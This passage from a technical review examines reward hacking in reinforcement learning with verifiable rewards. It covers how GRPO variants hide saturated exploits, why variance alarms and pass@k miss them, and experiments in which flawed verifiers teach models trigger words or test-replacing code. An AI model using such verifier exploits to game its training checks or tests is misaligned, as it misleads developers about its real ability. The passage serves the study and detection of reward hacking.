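A common remedy is to drop these groups. DAPO, a GRPO variant, samples extra prompts and discards those whose rollouts all passed or all failed. This removes no reward gradient, because the discarded advantages were zero, but it removes the saturated exploit from any statistic computed on the remaining batch, including the mean reward. The batch also fills up with mixed groups, where other exploits may still be spreading.

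Other methods avoid generating the rollouts. Kim and colleagues first draw a pilot sample for each prompt, then spend the rest of the budget on prompts whose pilot pass rate lies between 0.125 and 0.75. If every pilot rollout passes, they remove the prompt from later sampling. The method reached the accuracy of ordinary GRPO with up to 1.9 times fewer rollouts. A prompt on which an exploit sometimes works would get more rollouts under this scheme, but once the exploit always worked, the prompt would be removed and later rollouts would no longer show the exploit there.

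Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, use the training history instead of a pilot to decide which prompts to skip. When they trained models to call software tools, only about 20% of prompts produced any variance in reward. If every rollout on a prompt passed in one epoch (one pass through the training data), every rollout usually passed in the next epoch too, so they skip such prompts. Over most of training, the probability of this was above 0.8 for single-turn tasks and above 0.9 for multi-turn ones. A prompt on which the model reliably exploits the verifier would also be skipped, and the log would then stop collecting examples of the exploit. If developers want to check such a prompt with a strong verifier, the best time is before they skip it.

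Another approach is to add artificial failures to the group so that the passes score above its mean. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes made-up reward values when calculating the mean and standard deviation. Adding one value of 0.5 to a group of eight passes gives each pass an advantage of about 0.35. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that adds zeros. With three zeros, each of eight passes gets an advantage of about 0.61. This version raised the average benchmark score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 28.93 under GRPO to 30.70, but lowered that of a 4-billion-parameter model from 38.74 to 35.87.

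Yang and colleagues got better results from real failures. They had the model write deliberately incorrect solutions and put two in each group of eight, which raised the scores to 31.53 and 41.22. Nie and colleagues instead dropped the group average and gave every pass an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. With groups of four, their model reached 73.8% on GSM8K, compared with 28.4% when trained with the group average. With groups of eight, the scores were closer, at 85.8% and 81.7%.

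All of these methods keep reinforcing a group even when all of its rollouts pass. This can make the model more reliable if the passes are correct, but if they are exploits, training keeps strengthening them after ordinary GRPO would have stopped.

A graded reward for the reasoning can in principle separate exploits from correct answers. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to label each step of a passing answer, for example as useful, redundant or wrong, and turns the labels into a score. Unlike an added zero, these labels contain information that the pass/fail rewards lack, so two passing answers can have different advantages. This works against an exploit only if the judging model detects the flaw, and its labels never change the verifier's verdict on the final answer.

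### Variance as an alarm

The monitor described in rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy* raises an alarm when reward variance jumps. It records a baseline over the first 20 steps after a warm-up period, then issues a warning when variance exceeds three times the baseline and a critical alert at six times. It can also test whether individual rewards form two clusters. The reasoning is that when some rollouts use an exploit and others don't, their scores should move apart.

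This reasoning holds for a graded reward while the exploit is spreading. Suppose a judge adds a bonus of 0.5 to any response that contains some irrelevant feature. If half of the responses contain it, regardless of their quality, the bonus adds 0.0625 to the variance. If all of them contain it, the bonus adds no variance. An alarm based on variance would therefore have to detect the exploit while it is still spreading.

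With a pass/fail reward, the alarm can't fire at most starting pass rates. It requires the variance to triple, but the variance never exceeds 0.25, so the baseline must be below about 0.083, which means a starting pass rate below 9% or above 91%. Even in that range, the alarm can't distinguish learning from exploitation. A model that improves from a 5% to a 20% pass rate multiplies its variance by 3.4, whether it has learned the task or found an exploit. The test for two clusters can't separate the two cases either, because any mixture of 0s and 1s has two clusters. rlwatch advises users to raise the threshold for sparse 0/1 rewards, but its documentation gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

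A collapse in variance does not specifically indicate an exploit either. He and colleagues monitored the share of zero-variance groups across 245 training configurations and found that its early value explained about 62% of the variation in final accuracy. This is good evidence that it can predict stalled learning, but they did not test it on exploits. Variance can also collapse in ordinary training. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% while a model's accuracy levelled off. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trained models to operate phone apps, found that low-variance groups after training clustered most heavily near a mean reward of 1. Easier training problems or less random sampling could also reduce variance.

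The variance can collapse even when all the answers are bad. The blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a model that was trained to write short completions but began filling its whole length limit with random numbers. All eight completions in a group had the same length, so the standard deviation of the reward fell to zero and learning stopped. The post calls this reward hacking, but a completion of maximum length scores badly under a reward for brevity, so the zero variance seems to reflect a failed run rather than a successful exploit.

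Researchers who control the flaw in the reward have used other signals to date the start of hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for features such as self-praise to a judging model's score. They dated the onset to the point where two measures had both crossed a threshold: the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring responses that contained the feature. Hacking emerged in six of eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. Ordinary training has no known feature to check for and no score free of the flaw, so their automatic detector uses the prompts and responses along with the scores.

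A small experiment with a related alarm suggests that a change in a model's behavior is, by itself, weak evidence of hacking. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tested whether records from one model could be used to detect when another had started hacking a word game. The alarm measured how far the second model's choices had moved outside those in the records. It fired for every hacking model tested, but also for a model that had only become better at the game. None of six diagnostics passed the author's test for being specific to hacking. The study used a single 0.5-billion-parameter model and one random seed, and the hacking models had learned from a scripted teacher because seven attempts to produce hacking through GRPO had failed.

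Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, uses variance more narrowly, as one of the first things to check when the reward is stuck at zero. When the reward rises while evaluation scores fall, Verma advises looking at the components of the reward and at what the model is doing.

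## What pass@k and all-k success measure

Researchers who test a model usually summarize its repeated samples with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples passes. The all-k pass rate, sometimes written pass^k, is the probability that all k of them pass. If each sample on a problem passes independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

all-k pass rate = p^k.

Both metrics equal p when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k approaches 1 unless p is 0, and the all-k pass rate approaches 0 unless p is 1. When k is large, a model can therefore score well on pass@k by passing only occasionally, but it has to pass almost every time to score well on the all-k pass rate.

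### Estimating the two measures

Testers don't know p, so they draw n samples, count the c that pass, and work out how often k of those samples would have been enough. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k samples from n, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain no pass. The estimate of pass@k is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

By the same reasoning, the estimate of the all-k pass rate is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

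Suppose 3 of 10 samples pass and k is 2. Of the 45 possible pairs, 21 contain no passes and 3 contain two, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 0.53, and the all-2 pass rate is 3/45, or 0.07. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many repetitions. Putting c/n = 0.3 into the first two formulas instead gives 0.51 and 0.09. On average, this shortcut underestimates pass@k and overestimates the all-k pass rate.

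Neither estimate works well when n is close to k. For example, with a single training group of eight samples, the estimated all-8 pass rate can only be 0 or 1.

### A guesser, a solver and an exploiter

Three hypothetical models attempt the same problem. The guesser picks answers at random and passes 1% of the time. The solver has a sound method but sometimes makes mistakes, so it passes 80% of the time. The exploiter passes 98% of the time by giving a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

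| Model | Pass rate | pass@8 | pass@256 | All-8 pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Solver | 0.80 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.17 |
| Exploiter | 0.98 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.85 |

The guesser, the exploiter and the solver have nearly the same pass@256. On the all-8 pass rate, the guesser scores low, but the exploiter scores far above the solver even though it never gives a correct answer. Real exploits can have the same advantage, because a shortcut is often simpler than the task and leaves less room for mistakes. For example, returning the middle element of a list is easier to get right than handling odd and even lengths separately.

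### Base models at large k

Pass@k is central to a dispute over whether RLVR gives models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They reasoned that if training adds ability, the trained model should solve more problems than the original even when both get many attempts.

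The mathematics experiments mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and drew up to 1,024 samples per problem. The RLVR-trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models they were trained from overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

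Yue and colleagues also trained their own 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others. The scores are percentages.

| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at producing solutions already within its reach but narrows the range of problems it can solve. On the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the base model had missed.

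The base model overtakes trained models less consistently than Yue and colleagues' summary suggests. When they compared six training algorithms, the models trained with three of them beat the base model at pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems, and all six beat it on MATH500, an easier set. The margins were at most 1.2 points. The steady fall over 450 steps is stronger evidence, because it was measured in one model throughout training.

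### Requiring sound reasoning

A math verifier that checks only the final answer also passes lucky guesses, and a large k gives a model many chances to guess. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On the 2024 AIME, it did so for 5 of 6, leaving out an ambiguous case. For code, they relied on the tests, arguing that a guess is very unlikely to pass them all, but this argument doesn't rule out programs that exploit the tests.

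Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k was the wrong measure. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, named after the "chain of thought" (the model's written reasoning). It uses the same estimator as pass@k, but c is the number of samples with both a correct answer and sound reasoning. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter language model judge each one several times.

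In a comparison of Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, the base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 2025 problems are the better test because they came out after the base model's training data ended. The trained model's advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model already found correct solutions within a few tries, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

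The two sets of hand checks are compatible because a base model can reach most of its correct answers through flawed reasoning and still produce one sound solution if it gets enough attempts.

Wen and colleagues also found evidence that a model can have a near-perfect pass rate and still reason badly. After 180 steps of their own run, pass rates on the easier training problems were clustered near 1, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning, according to the judge.

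Wen and colleagues prove that a simplified form of GRPO makes sound reasoning more common if sound reasoning passes more often than flawed reasoning does. That assumption is plausible for a strict answer checker, but it fails for the solver and the exploiter above. Suppose a model uses the sound method half the time and the exploit the other half. The mean reward is 0.89 and the standard deviation is about 0.31, so a sound rollout has an average advantage of (0.80 − 0.89)/0.31, or −0.29, and an exploiting rollout has +0.29. GRPO would then make the sound method rarer because it passes less consistently. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce incorrect reasoning when their assumption fails.

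CoT-Pass@K depends heavily on the judge's accuracy, especially at large K. Suppose a model never reasons soundly but gets the right answer by luck in 2% of samples, and the judge wrongly approves 5% of those. Only one sample in a thousand then counts as a success, but CoT-Pass@1024 is 0.64. To reduce this risk, Wen and colleagues also reported results that required all of the judge's verdicts to be favorable, and checked some of its verdicts on hard problems themselves. Repeated verdicts help less when the judge makes the same mistake each time.

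### Setting a minimum success rate

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) accounts for guessing without judging the reasoning. Its measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its samples. At τ = 0.2, a problem counts if the model solves it in at least 20% of its samples.

Two hypothetical models illustrate the need for Cover@τ, the fraction of problems a model solves with probability at least τ. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With eight samples, A has a pass@8 of 0.996 and an all-8 pass rate of 0.004, while B scores 0.5 on both. A's Cover@τ is 1 up to τ = 0.5 and 0 above it, while B's is 0.5 at every threshold above zero.

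Averaged over a benchmark, pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 256, 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so the score mostly reflects whether a model ever succeeds. By the same derivation, the all-k pass rate is a weighted average with weights kτ^(k−1). At k = 8, 83% of that weight falls on thresholds above 80%.

On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a perfect pass@k with 8,192 samples, which Dragoi and colleagues attribute to guessing. They also tested the model on five kinds of mathematics problem, using versions that differed from the training problems. RLVR with GRPO raised the share of these problems that the model solved at least a fifth of the time from 14.94% to 22.66%, and the share it solved at least four-fifths of the time from 1.10% to 11.98%. By this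 measure, training greatly increased the number of problems the model could solve reliably.

The choice of threshold can change which training method looks best. On an integration task, GRPO beat a variant called KL-Cov 66.00% to 62.00% at τ = 0.2, but lost 48.67% to 56.33% at τ = 0.8. A high threshold also requires many samples per problem, since eight samples can't reliably distinguish a 90% success rate from a 98% one.

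Cover@τ removes most lucky guesses, but it does not protect against exploits. The exploiter above would count as solving its problem at every threshold up to 0.98, while the solver would count only up to 0.80.

### Why pass@k falls during training

Most researchers working on this in 2026 have accepted that pass@k often falls at large k after RLVR training, and have tried to explain why. Verma tested this on Qwen3-14B for about three dollars. After 200 training steps, pass@1 had risen by 2.1 points and pass@64 had fallen from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma took this as decisive evidence that RLVR "sharpens" a model without expanding its abilities, but the fall equals only one problem in thirty, so the result adds little evidence by itself.

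*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarizes one explanation for the loss. Training lowers the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, and less varied samples reach fewer of the rare solutions. But when Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of the trained model's sampling to match the base model's entropy, pass@k improved only slightly and stayed below the base model's. Lower entropy can therefore explain only part of the loss.

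*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the problem to the pass/fail reward, which is the same whether a model always gives one passing answer or spreads its samples over many. A penalty for moving away from the base model should in theory favor variety. With a very weak penalty, the ideal result is a model that gives only the base model's passing answers, in the same proportions as before.

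Real models can rarely match that ideal exactly, and Dymetman shows with a toy example how this can go wrong. Three of the five possible answers pass. One policy keeps almost the ideal mixture of passing answers but fails 7% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single passing answer and fails 2% of the time. When the penalty is weak enough, the training objective ranks the second policy above the first.

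Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the collapse to updates on problems that the model can already solve. If one of eight rollouts passes, the estimated pass rate is 1/8, which already makes pass@256 almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. Their calculation, which allows for the uncertainty in an estimate from eight rollouts, implies that a small improvement in pass rate raises pass@256 about 32 times as much on a problem with no passes as on a problem with one.

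Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but pass@256 fell because more problems went from solvable to unsolved.

Some of these gains could be luck, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. A second experiment is therefore better evidence of new ability. Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Such groups provide no learning signal in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group mean from identical rewards leaves zero. Their method skipped that subtraction and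 gave each failure a reward of −1, which pushed the model away from its wrong answers.

They then built a training method that concentrates on rarely solved problems. On the 2025 AIME, the method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. But the method was less reliable on one olympiad benchmark, where its pass@1 was 37.1% compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, suggests how rare solutions disappear. If a model finds the correct answer in 1% of samples, a group of eight will contain no correct answer 92% of the time and so provide no training signal. Meanwhile, updates on other problems make the model's usual answers more likely, and the rare solution may vanish before training rewards it. Zhou reports supporting experiments, but the scores for the base model and the first GRPO run exactly match those of Yue and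 colleagues at pass@1 and pass@256 on both benchmarks, even though Zhou describes a much longer training run. These scores should therefore not count as an independent replication.

Researchers don't yet know whether longer training would reverse the loss. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue from theory that it could. At first, training reinforces the good answers the model already samples often. Once those answers are close to certain, their probability rises little further, and a better answer that the model samples only occasionally can start to become more likely. Neither Yue and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues saw such a recovery in overall pass@256, though their runs may have been too short. All the experiments in this dispute used open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

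None of these explanations requires a faulty verifier, so a falling pass@256 is not a sign of an exploit. An exploit could also raise pass@256. A model that learns to replace the tests with its own `run_tests` function can pass problems that its base model never solved, and its pass@k curve will then look like evidence of new ability.

### Sampling until something passes

In everyday use, pass@k overstates what a developer gets from repeated sampling, because someone still has to pick out the correct answer. If the verifier picks the answer, accuracy can't exceed the share of passing answers that are correct, which is the ceiling in Iyengar's formula.

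Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. The model's pass@16 would be 0.97 with a perfect verifier. But with this one, the first answer to pass is correct with probability 0.20/(0.20 + 0.08), or 0.71, however many samples the developer draws. A model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt is therefore more accurate than this one, even if this one has unlimited samples.

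Stroebl and colleagues found this in practice. They used the original HumanEval tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited samples could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. They would have missed this gap if they had used the original tests for both purposes.

More attempts can also make the result worse if wrong answers are penalized. Suppose a correct program earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4. A passing program is then worth submitting only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct, so the weak model above should not submit anything. With this penalty, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even when extra attempts carried no penalty. Models usually pass easy problems within a few tries, so later attempts go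 mostly to hard problems, where a larger share of the passing programs are wrong.

The same problem occurs in mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic scores with manual checks and found that the gap between them persisted as the number of samples grew. Errors that the automatic scoring accepted were more common on harder benchmarks.

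If the verifier gives a graded score, developers can try to get past the ceiling by accepting only very high scores. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that results from small numbers of samples generally can't predict how well this will work. Two verifiers can produce the same accuracy up to some sampling budget, after which one approaches perfect accuracy and the other approaches zero. Accuracy can approach zero if the verifier gives its highest scores to wrong answers, as it might when an exploit scores better than any honest solution.

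The ceiling also applies to an idealized form of RLVR. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as the penalty for moving away from the starting model approaches zero, the best possible policy gives the same answers as sampling from that model until one passes. In the example above, RLVR could therefore raise the pass rate on a problem from 28% to 100%, but the share of correct answers only from 20% to 71%. The all-8 pass rate would also be 100%. It would still be 100% if training narrowed the model to a single passing answer, as Dymetman expects, but the model would then be either always right or always wrong on that problem.

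## Which verifier errors a model learns to repeat

If training narrows a model to a single answer that passes the verifier on a problem, that answer may be wrong. Experiments with deliberately flawed verifiers show that a verifier's error rate poorly predicts whether the answer will be right. Random errors mostly slow training, even when they are frequent. A much rarer error can ruin a model if a pattern in the model's answers reliably triggers it.

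### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarize a verifier's random errors in one number:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate.

Youden's J is a verifier's true positive rate (the share of correct responses it accepts) minus its false positive rate (the share of wrong responses it accepts). A verifier that accepts 90% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts responses at random has a J of 0. J is negative if the verifier accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones.

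J is also the average reward of a correct response minus that of a wrong one. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation σ, so the advantage of a correct response is on average J/σ higher than that of a wrong one.

Rad and colleagues' mathematical model predicts that when J is above zero, training makes correct responses more likely and accuracy approaches 100%, provided that the language model sometimes answers correctly at the start. If J is zero, the model predicts no consistent direction, and if J is below zero, it predicts that accuracy falls toward zero. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the verifier while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

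By this account, random errors change how fast a model learns but not how accurate it eventually becomes. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. Their equations imply that learning slows further near the end if the verifier rejects some correct answers. The model's error rate then eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, rather than 1/t² as it would without those rejections. Cutting a small error rate by a factor of 100 therefore takes 100 times as many steps instead of 10 times.

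In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP and measured the effect of noise in the test results. Each time a group came up, they swapped passes and failures in all of its results with a fixed probability. Without noise, the average score on held-out problems late in training was 0.890. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20%, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%.

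Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general threshold below which noise is harmless, although Arunkumar and colleagues cite them for the view that it is harmless up to 15%. Plesner and colleagues had only 90 held-out problems, and at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is its clean value multiplied by 1 − 2p, and this factor equals J. At 20% noise, the average update is weaker but still points in the right direction.

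Scattered errors seemed to do more harm than errors that flipped whole groups. The best score without noise was 0.900. With 10% noise, it was 0.891 when whole groups flipped, 0.864 when single rollouts flipped and 0.854 when single test results flipped, though the scattered conditions had only two runs each. This may be because scattered flips scramble the ranking within a group, while flipping the whole group either preserves the ranking or reverses it.

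Plesner and colleagues drew new noise every time a problem came up, so no wrong program passed reliably. They note that this does not represent a verifier with persistent blind spots. They also trained the same model with language models as verifiers, which predicted whether each program would pass its tests. The trained model's score peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, it then declined while the scores that judge gave kept rising. There was only one run per judge, and the results don't identify a particular exploit, but random errors alone probably wouldn't produce that pattern.

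### Errors that depend on the response

The J analysis assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to pass, so it can be wrong when a verifier has an exploit. Suppose a model writes a correct median program on 30% of rollouts, the middle-element function on 7%, and broken code on 63%. The three odd-length tests accept the correct program and the middle-element function but reject the broken code. The false positive rate is 7/70, or 0.1, so J is 0.9, which looks high.

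Once training has removed the broken code, every remaining wrong program is a middle-element function, so the false positive rate is 1 and J is 0. If the two accepted programs kept their original proportions, the model would be right 81% of the time but pass every time. The initial J did not predict this, because training changed which wrong answers the model produced.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of verifier errors under controlled conditions. They chose arithmetic problems, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a computer can check every answer exactly. They then added specific errors to the checker and tracked both the verifier reward and the true reward.

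The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, each trained for 500 steps with four rollouts per problem. With a perfect verifier, both models' true reward rose from roughly 0.2 to about 0.9.

Some of the added errors were random, and others depended on a trigger in the response. One flawed verifier accepted any answer within 10% of the correct one. Two more accepted any response that contained a particular word, "Certainly" or "python", whatever its answer. Another rejected correct answers if the response contained a displayed equation, which the models often used. After training, Egashira and colleagues tested the models on 500 new problems. The table shows the percentage that the models answered correctly.

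| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with a displayed equation | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

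Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but eventually reaches a similar level. Random errors had this effect, although OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false negatives also caused delays. The models stopped using displayed equations, and then learned the arithmetic almost as well as before.

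Even a verifier that rejected every answer written in English, an extreme false negative, only delayed learning. It gave almost no reward at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models could then earn reward for correct arithmetic.

In a plateau, the true reward improves but levels off too low. When the verifier accepted answers within 10% of the correct value, the false positive rate was close to 1 by about step 50. Almost every rollout then passed, so nearly all the advantages were zero and learning stalled. When "Certainly" was the trigger, the models began their responses with that word and mostly went on to reason correctly, but getting the answer right then added little to their reward.

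In a collapse, the true reward falls. When the trigger was "python", the models wrote Python-like code, followed it with a made-up output, and gave that number as the answer, rather than just adding the word to an otherwise normal solution. They could not run the code, so the answers were almost always wrong.

A model can have a high pass@k score even when its training has plateaued. With 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" error solved 90.0% of the problems at least once, and the one trained with a perfect verifier solved 91.0%. The flawed verifier mostly reduced how reliably the model solved problems.

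The three outcomes also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model and across three random seeds, but the outcome also depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw did not harm it. But it collapsed at most of the tolerances when the verifier accepted approximate answers.

### Conditional advantage and starting frequency

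"Certainly" and "python" are equally easy to type, and each earned a full reward every time. They led to different outcomes because they belong to different habits. Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. They use a perfect verifier to calculate the true advantage of every response, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger:

C(t) = average true advantage of the responses that contain trigger t.

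Suppose two of four responses are correct. Each correct response has a true advantage of +0.87, and each wrong one has a true advantage of −0.87. If the trigger appears in both correct responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (0.87 + 0.87 − 0.87)/3, or +0.29. The positive value means responses with the trigger are better than average. If the trigger appears in one correct response and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.29.

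To test whether this predicts the outcome, Egashira and colleagues used three-word phrases as triggers. They sampled 9,216 responses from OLMo before training and picked phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained a separate model for each of 51 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any response containing that phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
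|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau, whether they were common or rare. They occur in good solutions, so they spread as the model learns to solve the problems. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but usually faded if they were rare. The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model trained on it ended up repeating the prompt without answering.

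A phrase can become less common even if it always earns a reward, probably because the model's responses share parameters. Each update that reinforces a correct solution also reinforces its style. If the phrase doesn't fit that style, it can disappear before the model has sampled it often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

Calculating conditional advantage requires a perfect verifier, at least for a sample of responses, and a developer with a perfect verifier would normally train with it. A developer can still estimate conditional advantage by having experts check a few hundred responses before training, but only for a trigger the developer already suspects. These experiments also covered only one simple task.

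### How reliably the exploit works

In the main experiments, a response with the trigger always passed. Egashira and colleagues also tried triggers that worked only some of the time. When the verifier wrongly rewarded responses containing "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

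The results fit the way GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average. A correct answer passes every time, so it has a higher average reward than an exploit that passes half the time. The exploit can still spread while correct answers are rare, because its average reward is then higher than the group's. As the model improves, the group's average rises above the exploit's. The exploits that survive training are therefore likely to be the ones that pass most consistently.

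Some verifier errors are also hard for a model to trigger. One verifier accepted any response whose length fell within a narrow range. In most settings the false positive rate stayed below 0.3, and the errors only delayed training. The exploit worked best when the range was near 300 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), which was about the length responses reached in normal training.

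### Fewer errors, worse results

A verifier that makes fewer errors at the start can harm training more than one that makes more. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted approximate answers and removed its tolerance in one direction, so that the wrong answers it accepted were either all overestimates or all underestimates. The old verifier would have accepted all of these wrong answers too, yet the new one produced worse results, especially for OLMo, and in some cases performance collapsed where it had previously plateaued.

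Suppose the correct answer is 100. The original verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, and the stricter one accepts 100 to 110. If a model makes small errors in either direction, it is most likely to pass the original verifier when its answers center on 100, and the stricter one when they center on about 105. Both verifiers reward imprecise arithmetic, but the stricter one also rewards systematic overestimation.

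Given this result, the average error rate is not enough to choose between verifiers, and neither is J. Halving the tolerance lowers the initial false positive rate and leaves the true positive rate at 1, so J rises even though the outcome gets worse.

### Occasional access to a perfect verifier

If a perfect verifier is too expensive to use throughout training, a developer might use it occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tested this by switching between the flawed verifier and a perfect one. For errors that otherwise caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps turned most of the plateau into a delay. For "python", using it that often only slowed the collapse, but using it every other step prevented it.

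In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so their responses passed both verifiers. The flawed verifier then accepted everything and contributed almost no learning signal, while the models learned arithmetic from the perfect verifier's rewards. They gained real skill, but because their responses still contained the trigger, a later test with the flawed verifier would have given them near-perfect scores even on problems they got wrong.

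### When the share of accepted errors grows

Moya and colleagues derived a general condition for when errors the verifier accepts make up a growing share of the passes. The condition applies to an idealized version of training with tiny, noise-free steps, a fixed verifier and no false negatives.

They divide responses into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. For each group, there is a direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the log-probability of that group fastest. Call these directions C for correct responses, E for accepted errors and R for rejected responses. Let q be the share of passes that are errors. That share grows if

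(E − C) · (C − R) + q × |E − C|² > 0.

The dot stands for the dot product, which is positive if two directions broadly agree and negative if they oppose each other.

The first term, which Moya and colleagues call correctness-to-hack leakage, measures a side effect of learning. It is positive if changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct responses. The second term, hack bias, reflects the reward that accepted errors receive directly. It is never negative and grows with q because common errors contribute more to each update.

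Suppose the first term is −1 and |E − C|² is 4:

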